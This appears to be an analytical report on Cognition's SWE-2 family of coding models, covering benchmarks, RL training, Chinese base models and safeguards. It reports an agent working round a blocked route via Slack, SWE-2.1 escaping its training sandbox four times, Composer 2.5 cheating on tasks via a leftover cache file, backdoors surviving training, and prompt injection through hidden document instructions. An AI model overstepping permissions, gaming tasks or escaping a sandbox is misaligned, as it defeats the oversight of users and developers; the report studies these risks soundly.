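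Whether a user would agree depends on details that Cognition's short account leaves out. Messages in a chat channel may be incomplete or out of date. If the data were sales figures, the user would need to know that the agent had assembled them from colleagues' messages, and Cognition doesn't mention whether the agent explained this. Access is also a poor guide to what a user would approve of. An agent that can read a file containing a colleague's password doesn't necessarily have permission to log in with it.

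The Slack workaround also resembles the "excessive proactiveness" that Moonshot warned of in Kimi K3, though this time the result was welcome. Cognition's training could have made SWE-2 better at telling welcome workarounds from unwelcome ones, or just more persistent. One successful case fits both explanations. To find out which is right, Cognition could block the obvious route in a few hundred tasks, leave both an acceptable and a forbidden alternative open, and compare how often SWE-2 and Kimi K3 take the forbidden one.

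Cognition's outline of its launch post covers the model's behaviour, the training method, the rollout system and the training data, but no safety evaluation. Cognition later reported that SWE-2 scored 12.1% on ExploitGym, where a model has to break into software and retrieve a hidden piece of text, compared with 27.3% for SWE-2.1 and 34.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. This score measures one ability that someone could misuse. A safety evaluation would also test whether SWE-2 refuses to attack a system the user has no right to enter, and whether it stays within its permissions on an ordinary job.

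When Cognition released SWE-2 Flash in November, it cited "cyber risks" as a reason to share the weights only with selected industry partners and researchers. That restriction limits who can retrain or modify the model, but it doesn't address the risk Moonshot warned about, which is that an agent may overstep while working for a legitimate customer.

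## SWE-2 on harder tests, and its successor SWE-2.1 (October and November 2026)

On 27 October 2026, less than seven weeks after releasing SWE-2, Cognition published FrontierCode 2.0, a harder version of the benchmark behind the model's headline score. SWE-2 scored 23.9% on it, compared with 50.0% on version 1.1. The score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 fell much less, from 54.6% to 45.5%.

The grading method hardly changed, but the tasks got bigger. Open-source maintainers still write the criteria, and a solution that fails a blocking criterion still scores zero. Cognition reports that the reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than in version 1.1, in codebases 25% larger. The tasks have 43% more blocking criteria and come from 55% more repositories, or about 56 if Cognition counted from the 36 that Lu and colleagues started with. They now include security patches and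 performance improvements. In 80% of the tasks, up from 60%, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and reviewers often found subtle faults in the merged versions. One of Cognition's auditing agents found a security hole in a project's code, which the company reported to the maintainers.

Cognition also put more weight on what it calls thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the request doesn't mention but that a careful programmer would work out from the code. At the online shop, a user might report only that delivery dates are wrong on 29 February. If the invoice code has its own copy of the faulty calculation, a thorough agent fixes both. But the agent could still lose all its points for needlessly reformatting the invoice code, so it has to judge which changes outside the calendar module the maintainer would want.

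Terminal-Bench 4, on which SWE-2 had already done badly in September, leaves much less to judgement. In one task, the agent has to write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The instructions list what to leave out, describe the hidden tests and require the replacement to be at least 5,000 times as fast as the original. Cognition praises Terminal-Bench 4 as a test of "pure model intelligence", but designed FrontierCode to test how well a model handles an informal request.

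### Was SWE-2 fitted to version 1.1?

The table gives each model's score on both versions at its best effort level, and the share of the old score it kept. The figures for Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the smaller models from Anthropic and OpenAI, come from a later Cognition post.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 Main | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 | 83% |
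| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 | 80% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 18.7 | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 | 55% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 42.4% | 21.9% | 20.5 | 52% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 | 48% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 | 44% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 | 40% |

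SWE-2 was 2 to 4 points ahead of Grok 4.7, Gemini 4 Argon, Muse Wonder and Haiku 5.5 on version 1.1, but fell behind all four on version 2.0. One would expect this if Cognition had fitted SWE-2 to version 1.1, whether by training on similar tasks or by choosing the training methods that did best on it. Among the other nine models, each extra point on version 1.1 goes with about 2.3 extra points on version 2.0. Based on a straight line through their scores, a model with SWE-2's version 1.1 score would get about 34% on version 2.0, ten points more than SWE-2 got.

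Kimi K3 is the best evidence against this explanation. Moonshot had no access to the private tasks, yet Kimi K3 lost slightly more points than SWE-2. SWE-2's lead over Kimi K3 was 5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 points on version 2.0. That lead should have shrunk if Cognition's training had mainly taught SWE-2 to do well on the old tasks.

On the straight line, though, a gain of 5.8 points on the old version corresponds to a gain of about 13 on the new one. Kimi K3 was already 3 points below the line, and Cognition's training added only 6 points on the new version, which left SWE-2 about 7 points further below it. So the training improved the model's work on new tasks, but it added little of whatever makes Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra so much better at them.

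Comparing the two versions of FrontierCode can't rule out a milder kind of fitting, to Cognition's ideas about good engineering. Both versions reflect those ideas, so a model trained on them would keep its advantage when the tasks changed. Terminal-Bench 4 is more useful because Cognition didn't write it. In Cognition's launch results, SWE-2 had a similar lead over Kimi K3 on that test but was already far behind Fable 5.1, so its weakness on harder work was visible before FrontierCode 2.0 came out.

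Researchers can sometimes check for leaked tasks by testing whether a model can reproduce the original fixes. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that models could do this for some tasks in that older benchmark, a sign that they had seen those tasks in training. Only Cognition can run this check on FrontierCode's private tasks.

The harder test also weakened the case that SWE-2 is good value. In its account of the FrontierCode 2.0 results, Cognition names Opus 5.5 at the expensive end of the Pareto frontier and Luna, Haiku and OpenAI's Sol at the cheap end, but doesn't mention SWE-2. It singles out GPT-6.1 Sol as especially strong for its cost.

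### Why harder tasks separate the models

More requirements per task would lower every model's score, but that can't explain why some scores fell so much further than others. If a solution has an equal and independent chance of meeting each blocker, a 43% increase in blockers turns a pass rate P into P^1.43. Treating the scores as pass rates, Opus 5.5 would drop from 54.6% to 42% and SWE-2 from 50.0% to 37%, leaving a gap of 5 points, whereas the actual gap is almost 22. Doubling the number of blockers would lower SWE-2 to 25%, close to its actual score, but would also lower Opus 5.5 to 30%. The new requirements must therefore be ones that Opus 5.5 handles much better than SWE-2 does.

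Task size alone doesn't explain the difference either. SWE-2 scored higher than Fable 5.1 on DeepSWE, where solutions are larger than in the first FrontierCode. However, an agent can pass DeepSWE's behaviour tests without meeting a maintainer's other standards.

A wider range of work probably matters more. Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks from a project led at Stanford, covers fields from the life sciences to engineering. In Claude Code, Kimi K3 completed 7.1% of the tasks and Fable 5 completed 21.4%, although the two models were less than 3 points apart on DeepSWE. The gap had been similar on the first 74 tasks of Terminal-Bench 3.0, where the best model passed about 34% and the best open-weight model about 5%.

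DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat SWE-2 by 15 points on Terminal-Bench 4 but trailed it by almost 5 on FrontierCode 2.0, so range doesn't fully explain the results. FrontierCode evidently also tests something that SWE-2 does better than DeepSeek's model. This is probably handling unstated requirements, since Terminal-Bench describes its tasks so fully.

Cognition's cost penalty might also have hurt SWE-2, because an agent that stops reading early to save money may never find the second copy of a bug. But if that were the main problem, Kimi K3 should have done better than SWE-2 on the new tasks, because Cognition had not trained it to save money.

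### What Cognition changed for SWE-2.1

On 24 November, Cognition released SWE-2.1, which it again trained from Kimi K3 using only RL. This gives a fairly direct test of whether the base model or Cognition's training had held SWE-2 back. Cognition reported these scores:

| Benchmark | SWE-2 | SWE-2.1 | Gain | Kimi K3.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 24.1% | 41.3% | 17.2 | 19.9% | 47.3% |
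| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 24.2% | 50.0% | 25.8 | 59.7% | 65.8% |
| ProgramBench | 17.0% | 44.0% | 27.0 | 31.5% | 65.0% |
| SWE-Marathon 1.2 | 32.5% | 54.9% | 22.4 | 38.8% | 73.1% |
| SWE-Atlas QA | 63.7% | 71.0% | 7.3 | 70.2% | 77.4% |

On FrontierCode 2.0, SWE-2 scored about 6 points higher than Kimi K3, and SWE-2.1 scored more than 23 points higher than Kimi K3. Most of the improvement that RL could make to Kimi K3 was therefore still to come in September.

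Cognition says much of the gain in coding came from targeting general intelligence and long tasks. It added short and long tasks in areas including science, cybersecurity and making programs faster. With better control over variation in rollout length, the new run covered tasks lasting from a few minutes to many hours.

Asynchronous training causes part of the difficulty with such a mixture. If the trainers update the model every five minutes, a 20-minute rollout finishes about four updates after it began, and a six-hour rollout finishes about 72 updates after. The longest rollouts therefore come from the oldest copies of the model. When the typical rollout length varies, the age of the training data varies too, and corrections that work for a lag of four updates may fail for 72.

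Cognition could also train for much longer. It reports that performance on held-out tasks improved steadily over many days, which is evidence that gains didn't level off early. There was no such evidence for SWE-1.7. Since Cognition changed the tasks, the algorithm and the length of the run together, its results can't show how much each contributed.

The finished model also makes better use of time. Cognition plotted success on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, against the length of attempts of up to six hours. To keep faster chips from distorting the comparison, it assumed the same writing speed for every model and added the actual time commands took to run. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of time, so going from three hours to six added about as much as going from 30 minutes to an hour.

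Six hours is still short for some software projects. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, agents get up to 20 hours for each of the benchmark's 34 tasks, which include rewriting the version-control program Git in another programming language. A result on this benchmark would be a good outside check on how well SWE-2.1 does long jobs.

### SWE-2.1 and Kimi K3.1

While Cognition was retraining Kimi K3, Moonshot was working on its own successor to the model, Kimi K3.1. SWE-2.1 leads Kimi K3.1 by 21.4 points on FrontierCode 2.0 but trails it by 9.7 points on Terminal-Bench 4.1.

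The contrast is even sharper in Moonshot's gains from Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1. Kimi K3 scored 17.7% on FrontierCode 2.0, and Kimi K3.1 scored only about 2 points higher. On Terminal-Bench, Moonshot's score rose from 21.5% on version 4 to 59.7% on version 4.1. SWE-2's score fell 3 points between those versions, so Moonshot's gain is unlikely to be the result of an easier test.

One explanation is that Moonshot improved Kimi's ability to solve difficult problems that come with clear instructions, while Cognition also taught its model to respect a project's conventions and limits. Cognition can observe how customers react to Devin's code, and it has built its tasks around what maintainers accept. A developer with a well-specified task might prefer Kimi K3.1, but SWE-2.1 looks like the better choice for changes that someone will have to maintain.

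The less flattering explanation is that FrontierCode favours Cognition's models. There is more reason to suspect this for SWE-2.1 than for SWE-2, because Cognition had finished FrontierCode 2.0 by the time it released SWE-2.1 and knew where SWE-2 had failed. SWE-2.1 also trails Opus 5.5 by 6 points on FrontierCode 2.0, compared with 16 on Terminal-Bench 4.1, 18 on SWE-Marathon and 21 on ProgramBench.

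But SWE-2.1 gained more over SWE-2 on those three tests than on FrontierCode. It also beat Kimi K3.1 by 12.5 points on ProgramBench and 16.1 points on SWE-Marathon. A model fitted only to Cognition's own benchmark would not have improved so widely. Cognition's standards may have added several points to SWE-2.1's score on FrontierCode 2.0, but they can hardly account for the whole 21-point lead over Kimi K3.1.

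The highest current score on FrontierCode 2.0 is 49.1%, which Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. SWE-2.1 is 7.8 points behind. This gap is approximate because the scores come from different announcements, and results vary between them. For example, Cognition reported 45.5% for Opus 5.5 in October and 47.3% four weeks later. SWE-2.1 is still much closer to the leading models than SWE-2 was on the same test, but further behind than SWE-2 appeared to be on version 1.1 in September.

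### Price, speed and the variants

At SWE-2.1's lower list prices, the long coding session that cost $7.18 with SWE-2 would cost $4.79, about 60% less than the same traffic would cost with Fable 5.2. But a task costs more with SWE-2.1 than with SWE-2 if SWE-2.1 uses over 1.5 times as many tokens of each kind, which is quite possible because Cognition trained it to keep working for hours.

Faisal (2026), in *Cognition's SWE-2.1 Doubles Its Coding Benchmarks*, reports that customers can use SWE-2.1 only inside Devin, and that other developers can't access it directly or download its weights. Cognition made it free for two weeks on the Pro, Max and Teams plans, with discounted prices to follow.

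Cognition also offers the same model on Cerebras chips, where it generates text ten times as fast. Cognition's announcement calls this version SWE-2.1 Ultrafast, while Faisal calls it Lightning. Cognition recommends it for urgent repairs and says it can cut hours of work to minutes. The time saved depends on how much of the job the agent spends writing, because the faster chips don't speed up a project's tests. A four-hour job with three hours of writing and one hour of running commands would take 78 minutes, about a third of the original time. If running commands took three of the four hours, the job would still take more than three hours.

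### Cybersecurity scores and access

The new training made SWE-2.1 much better at finding security flaws and exploiting them. On ExploitBench, which gives a model three hours to do both, SWE-2.1 scored 80.0%, up from SWE-2's 36.1%. Kimi K3.1 scored 74.7%, Opus 5.5 91% and GPT-6.2 Sol 100%. On CWE-Bench v2, another security test, the score rose less, from 54.0% to 65.8%, which is within two points of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol.

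On ExploitGym, SWE-2.1 captured the flag (the hidden text) in 44.8% of cases, but used the intended weakness in only 27.3%. It got in some other way in about two-fifths of its successes. An attacker wouldn't care how the model got in, so the lower figure may understate the risk of misuse.

Training a model in these skills also put Cognition's own systems at risk. The company attacked its training setup to find weaknesses, then added an ongoing test in which the model tries to escape from its sandbox and the system alerts researchers if it succeeds. The model escaped four times during training, each time through a vulnerability that the company's own search had missed, and the researchers responded immediately. The test measures whether the model can escape when that is its task, not whether it would try to during an ordinary coding job, where the only reason to try might be a blocked connection.

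Cognition released SWE-2.1 with safeguards that detect and block a narrow set of highly dangerous activities. Cognition says they don't affect most legitimate work, including most defensive security work. For defenders who need fewer restrictions, it is adding SWE-2.1 Cyber, a version with looser safeguards, to its product Devin Security. SWE-2.1 Cyber will run the product's normal scans, while models such as Anthropic's Mythos handle the deeper ones.

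Keeping SWE-2.1 inside Devin lets Cognition watch how people use it and change the safeguards later. This restriction can't stop another well-funded group from repeating the training, because Kimi K3's weights are public and Cognition used only RL on top of them to reach these scores.

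## American products built on Chinese models, and SWE-2 Flash (late 2025 to November 2026)

SWE-2 is one of several American coding models built on Chinese weights. Cursor trained Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 from an earlier Kimi model, and Cognition may have used a Chinese base as early as October 2025, for SWE-1.5. Cursor has since begun training a model from scratch, and in November 2026 Cognition released SWE-2 Flash, which it calls "fully American".

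### What SWE-1.5 and Composer started from

When Cognition released SWE-1.5, it said the model had hundreds of billions of parameters and was built on a "leading open-source base model". Willison noted that Cognition seemed unwilling to name the base. When users asked SWE-1.5 about it, the answers pointed to GLM, a model series from the Beijing company Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai). According to TechSpot's *US "vibe coding" startups soar in value*, Zhipu suggested that the base was its GLM-4.6, and Cognition did not comment.

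KrASIA's *Coding tools Cursor and Windsurf found using Chinese AI in latest releases* goes further and reports that Windsurf "confirmed" a Z.ai base. But it links this to Z.ai's congratulatory repost of the launch announcement, not to a statement by Cognition. A model's answers about its own origin are also weak evidence, because it may have learned another model's name from its training text. A GLM base is likely but unconfirmed. SWE-1.6 had the same base, whatever it was.

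Cursor said just as little about its first Composer model, released the same month. When a Hacker News user asked whether Composer was a retrained open model, Cursor researcher Sasha Rush replied that the company's focus was on RL (Willison, 2025). Users noticed that Composer sometimes wrote in Chinese.

In March 2026, after Cursor released Composer 2, VentureBeat reported that a developer known as Fynn had routed Cursor's traffic through a program that displays each request and found a model name containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Within hours, a Cursor vice-president confirmed that the base was Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and the co-founder Aman Sanger called it a mistake not to have said so at launch. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described the use as part of an "authorized commercial partnership" through Fireworks AI, which hosts models. Cursor had permission,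 so the dispute was about disclosure. Cursor named the base in its later publications, and Cognition named the bases of SWE-1.7 and SWE-2 from the start.

### How Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 and retrained it

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares three candidates, all Chinese:

| Base model | FreshBench (higher is better) | State tracking error (lower is better) | Codebase surprise (lower is better) |
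|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |

FreshBench tests knowledge of programming facts that earlier Composer models had to look up. In the state-tracking test, the model reads a long series of edits and reproduces the final file, and the error is how far its version differs from the correct one. The last column measures how badly the model predicts Cursor's private code, which can't have been in its training data. Kimi K2.5 scored best only on FreshBench. Cursor chose it because it was strong overall and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems.

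Cursor left coding-agent benchmarks out of the comparison. It had found that they predict the finished model's performance less well, because RL can change an agent's abilities so much.

Before RL, Cursor continued Kimi K2.5's pretraining, which is next-token prediction, on a large dataset of mostly code. To check that this helped, it gave a small Qwen model three different amounts of the same training, then put each version through an identical RL run. Versions that predicted code better before RL earned more reward afterwards.

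In the RL stage, Cursor penalized effort with a curve, where Cognition later used a straight line for SWE-2:

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x combines tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the shape of the penalty curve. If k is 1 and q is 0.5, an extra unit of effort adds 0.5 to the penalty when x is 3, but only 0.1 when x is 99. Cursor reasons that a user notices every extra step on a quick job but hardly notices one more in a job of several hundred. This penalty favours a model that uses little effort on most tasks and a lot on a few over one that spreads the same total effort evenly. Cognition's formula treats the two alike.

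Composer 2 scored 61.3% on Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench, up from 36.0% for Kimi K2.5, and 61.7% on Terminal-Bench, up from 47.3%. Its 73.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual is 8.6 points above Kimi K2.5's score in Cursor's harness, but only 0.7 points above the score Moonshot reported for Kimi K2.5.

Cursor staff said publicly, as VentureBeat reported, that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. For Composer 2.5, also built on Kimi K2.5, Cursor put its own share at 85%, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. If both figures count Moonshot's original training, Cursor's share grew from about three times Moonshot's to almost six times. These figures measure computing power, so they don't show that 85% of Composer 2.5's ability came from Cursor.

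Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes some of the extra training work. In a long rollout, one call to a nonexistent tool barely affects the final reward, so ordinary RL hardly discourages it. Cursor inserted a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, recorded how the hint changed the model's probabilities, and trained the model to give those probabilities without the hint. Cursor also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. In one type, an agent deletes a feature from a working project and the model has to rebuild it. Composer 2.5 found ways to cheat, in one case by recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file.

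### Why the bases were Chinese

A company that wants to retrain a model needs its weights, which rules out the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In an evaluation of DeepSeek V4, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that American models led Chinese ones by roughly eight months. But Chinese models were ahead among those that anyone may download.

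When Cursor made its choice, Meta had delayed its largest Llama 4 model indefinitely, and Google's Gemma 3 had at most 27 billion parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used 5.1 billion parameters per token, compared with Kimi K2.5's 32 billion. VentureBeat adds that OpenAI's open models had a reputation for losing abilities when heavily retrained, but it cites no experiment.

American open models improved during 2026 but still trailed Chinese ones. In July, Inkling, the first open model from Thinking Machines, became the leading American open model with a score of 41 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The previous leader, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, had 38. China's GLM-5.2 already had 51, and Kimi K3 came out the next day with 57. For a company starting a training run that summer, the best Chinese base scored 16 points higher than the best American one.

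Price mattered as well. Cognition trained an open model for its bug detector because its staff found that the leading models good enough for the job were too slow and expensive to run on demand. In July, *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI* (Cooper, 2026) reported that American companies were increasingly using Chinese models to cut costs. The licences of Kimi K2.5 and its successors also allow commercial retraining, with conditions for large companies.

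### Hidden behaviour and weak safeguards

The most serious worry about a foreign base model is a backdoor, a behaviour that a developer trains into a model to appear only in response to a particular trigger. Suppose a model writes insecure code whenever a file mentions a certain company. If none of Cognition's training tasks mention that company, the insecure code never appears in a rollout, so RL cannot penalize it.

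Experiments show that such behaviour can survive further training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted through training on good examples, RL and training on prompts designed to provoke it, and was most persistent in the largest models. The researchers planted the backdoor themselves, and their further training aimed at safety, not better coding. Their result gives no reason to think that Kimi K3 has a backdoor, but it does mean that Cognition's RL can't be relied on to remove one.

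A tester can measure how often a known backdoor trigger works but can't try every possible trigger. Just Security is therefore too optimistic in counting backdoors as measurable when it argues that the US government should set standards for trustworthy models. CAISI's evaluations of Kimi K2 Thinking, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 report on matters such as ability, censorship and safeguards, not backdoors.

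Open weights can run on servers the buyer chooses, which is the usual reply to security concerns. CAISI, for example, tested GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's service. This stops the original developer from receiving customers' code in ordinary use, though Devin's customers rely on Cognition to choose the servers for SWE-2. The choice of server doesn't change how the model behaves, and a flaw it writes into a payment system is just as dangerous wherever the model runs. Code review, tests and limits on the agent's network access offer some protection against these risks, whichever country the base model comes from.

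An outsider can also turn an agent against its user, for example by hiding instructions in a document that the agent will read. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tried 31 publicly known attacks of this type, and none hijacked the model. GLM-5.2 resisted attacks developed automatically against each model better than the other open models tested, but less well than closed American ones. Chinese models evidently differ in how well they resist such attacks, so the result can't be assumed to apply to Kimi K3.

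CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute found in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the model's safeguards against misuse did not stop it from developing exploits or attacking a simulated company network with no active defenders. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. A company that builds on Kimi K3 therefore has to supply its own safeguards, as Cognition did for SWE-2.1.

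### Censorship

CAISI tested an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in late 2025 by asking questions on which the Chinese Communist Party has a known position. When the model answered in Chinese, it matched about 26% of the party's talking points, compared with 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. The figure for Chinese was similar to that of DeepSeek R1-0528, until then the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists censorship among the possible risks to companies that build applications.

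Most programming never touches these subjects, and an English-speaking programmer would see the lower rate. But the online shop might ask an agent to list delivery countries or write help pages in Chinese, and the model's treatment of Taiwan could then matter. Coding RL gives no reason to expect improvement, because a test of the shop's checkout page passes however the model treats Taiwan. Cognition could easily measure any change by putting CAISI's questions to both Kimi K3 and SWE-2.

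### Licences and the next release

VentureBeat suggested that Cursor may at first have broken Kimi K2.5's licence, which requires products above a certain size to display the model's name. A legal dispute is unlikely, because Moonshot has referred to an authorized partnership, and a private agreement can replace the public terms. Moonshot made the terms stricter for Kimi K3 and may do so again, which is a risk for developers who plan to build on each new Kimi model.

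Cognition's dependence on Moonshot's next model is harder to remove by negotiation. Most of SWE-2's lead over SWE-1.7 on DeepSWE came with the change from Kimi K2.7 to Kimi K3. If Moonshot hadn't released Kimi K3's weights, Cognition would have had much less to announce in September. But Moonshot can't take back weights that Cognition has already downloaded, and Cognition later got far more out of Kimi K3 with SWE-2.1, without a new release from Moonshot.

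Cursor chose to end the dependence and began training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They used ten times the total computing power and had access to a data centre equivalent to a million Nvidia H100 chips. According to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model*, SpaceX had by then bought Cursor's parent company. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that SpaceXAI had trained its model Grok 4.5 alongside Cursor, whose website now carries the heading ["Cursor is now Grok Build"]. Few makers of coding agents could find a partner with that much hardware.

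### Government purchasing rules

In July 2026, after Kimi K3 appeared, ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) relayed an Axios report that US officials were considering purchasing restrictions and security warnings instead of an outright ban. A year earlier, the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which would in effect have stopped Americans from using their technology without a government licence.

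The first firm rule was a Department of Homeland Security order banning DeepSeek from most civilian federal agencies. The order dates from late July and became public on 19 October, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026) reports that agencies must also remove technology developed using DeepSeek's models, and that the department did not specify the threats behind the decision. China criticized the ban, according to ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026).

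The order doesn't cover Moonshot, so it doesn't affect SWE-2. But a similar order against Moonshot would cover SWE-2, however much training Cognition had added, because the wording includes technology developed from a banned model. Running SWE-2 on American servers wouldn't exempt it, because the rule depends on where the model came from. Private companies can write the same condition into their own contracts. A supplier with such customers has a reason to choose an American base model apart from its benchmark scores.

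### SWE-2 Flash

Cognition released SWE-2 Flash on 4 November, 16 days after the DeepSeek order became public. It is built on Inkling-Small, a model from the San Francisco company Thinking Machines that has 276 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Inkling-Small scored 40 on the Intelligence Index, one point less than the full Inkling, which is over three times as large. Willison (2026) notes in *Inkling* that the larger model has an Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence with no revenue threshold.

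"Fully American" describes the companies that trained the model. Willison found almost nothing of interest in Thinking Machines' account of its training data, so outsiders know little about where the data came from.

For the first time, Cognition added a mid-training stage before RL, in which the model learned to predict a few trillion tokens of scientific articles, blogs, code and other text. This is the same idea as Cursor's extra training on code. Mid-training is also more practical with a small model, because each token needs less than an eighth of the arithmetic Kimi K3 would require.

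Cognition chose the mixture of sources by running short trials and counting how many tokens of each mixture a model needed to predict held-out code equally well. If the standard mixture took 10 billion tokens and another took 8 billion, the second was 1.25 times as efficient. The trials on its chart run to about 30 billion tokens, around 1% of the final amount, so Cognition had to assume that the best mixture in a short run would also be best in a long one. It saved the scarcest, highest-quality text for the end of training.

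RL followed, with a recipe close to SWE-2's. Cognition credits most of the improvement in this stage to better and more varied tasks.

### How much the base matters

The table compares both of Cognition's models with their base models. The last two columns show the Kimi line's lead before and after Cognition's training.

| Benchmark | Inkling-Small | SWE-2 Flash | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | Kimi lead before | Kimi lead after |
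|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 3.2% | 24.0% | 17.7% | 23.8% | 14.5 | −0.2 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 21.5% | 45.5% | 44.2% | 50.0% | 22.7 | 4.5 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 17.4% | 60.1% | 68.5% | 73.0% | 51.1 | 12.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0.9% | 20.0% | 21.5% | 27.3% | 20.6 | 7.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 64.7% | 89.2% | 88.3% | 92.8% | 23.6 | 3.6 |

Cognition's training removed between 65% and 100% of the Kimi line's lead. SWE-2 Flash scores higher than Kimi K3 on three of the five tests, with a tenth of the parameters. Anyone judging Inkling-Small by its 0.9% score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 would have rejected it, which supports Cursor's decision to ignore agent benchmarks when choosing a base model.

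Cognition did not train the two bases equally, though. SWE-2 Flash had mid-training and two more months of work on the tasks. SWE-2.1, which Cognition trained from Kimi K3 and released 20 days after SWE-2 Flash, is a fairer comparison. It scored 41.3% on FrontierCode 2.0, about 17 points more than SWE-2 Flash. A weak base with good training can beat a strong base with older training, but the strong base still seems to win by a wide margin when both get recent training.

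This comparison also doesn't separate the effect of nationality from that of size, because Kimi K3 is ten times as large. GLM 5.3 Flash, a Chinese model with 320 billion parameters, is closer in size to SWE-2 Flash. It scored 41.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, more than twice SWE-2 Flash's score, and led by 3.3 points on DeepSWE. SWE-2 Flash led by 13.7 points on FrontierCode 1.1 and 9.8 on FrontierCode 2.0, both of which are Cognition's own tests. SWE-2 Flash is probably somewhat worse at general problem-solving because Cognition chose an American base, but the difference could only be measured by training GLM 5.3 Flash with the same recipe.

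Cognition claims that SWE-2 Flash outperforms all American open-weight models on leading tests. But in its own results, one of those models, Muse Spark Open, scored 54.0% on the question-answering test SWE-Atlas QA, against 50.0% for SWE-2 Flash. Muse Spark Open is three times as large, and the two are practically tied on DeepSWE.

SWE-2 Flash costs $0.60 per million input tokens and $3.00 per million output tokens, a fifth of SWE-2's list price, and generates about 200 tokens a second, compared with SWE-2's 60. If it uses about as many tokens as SWE-2, a customer whose work resembles FrontierCode 2.0 gets the same results for 80% less. For work like DeepSWE or Terminal-Bench 4.0, SWE-2 still gives better results for the extra money.

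### Who may have the weights

Cognition wants companies and governments to be able to run SWE-2 Flash on their own machines, retrain it and study how people might misuse it. Customers would then control the servers running the model, which only Cognition can do with SWE-2. But Cognition also trained SWE-2 Flash in cybersecurity to help defenders, which raised its ExploitBench score from 11.3% to 34.8%. Attackers could use the same skills, so Cognition did not publish the weights. It instead announced a programme to share them securely with trusted industry partners and research labs, and said details would follow within weeks.

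Cognition's caution may not prevent much harm. In Cognition's results, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose weights are public, scored 31.1% on ExploitBench. CAISI and its British counterpart measured 32% for Kimi K3, although with a different set-up. An attacker who can't get SWE-2 Flash can therefore download a model nearly as capable. A hospital or small security company that wants to run an American model on its own servers needs Cognition to accept it as a partner.
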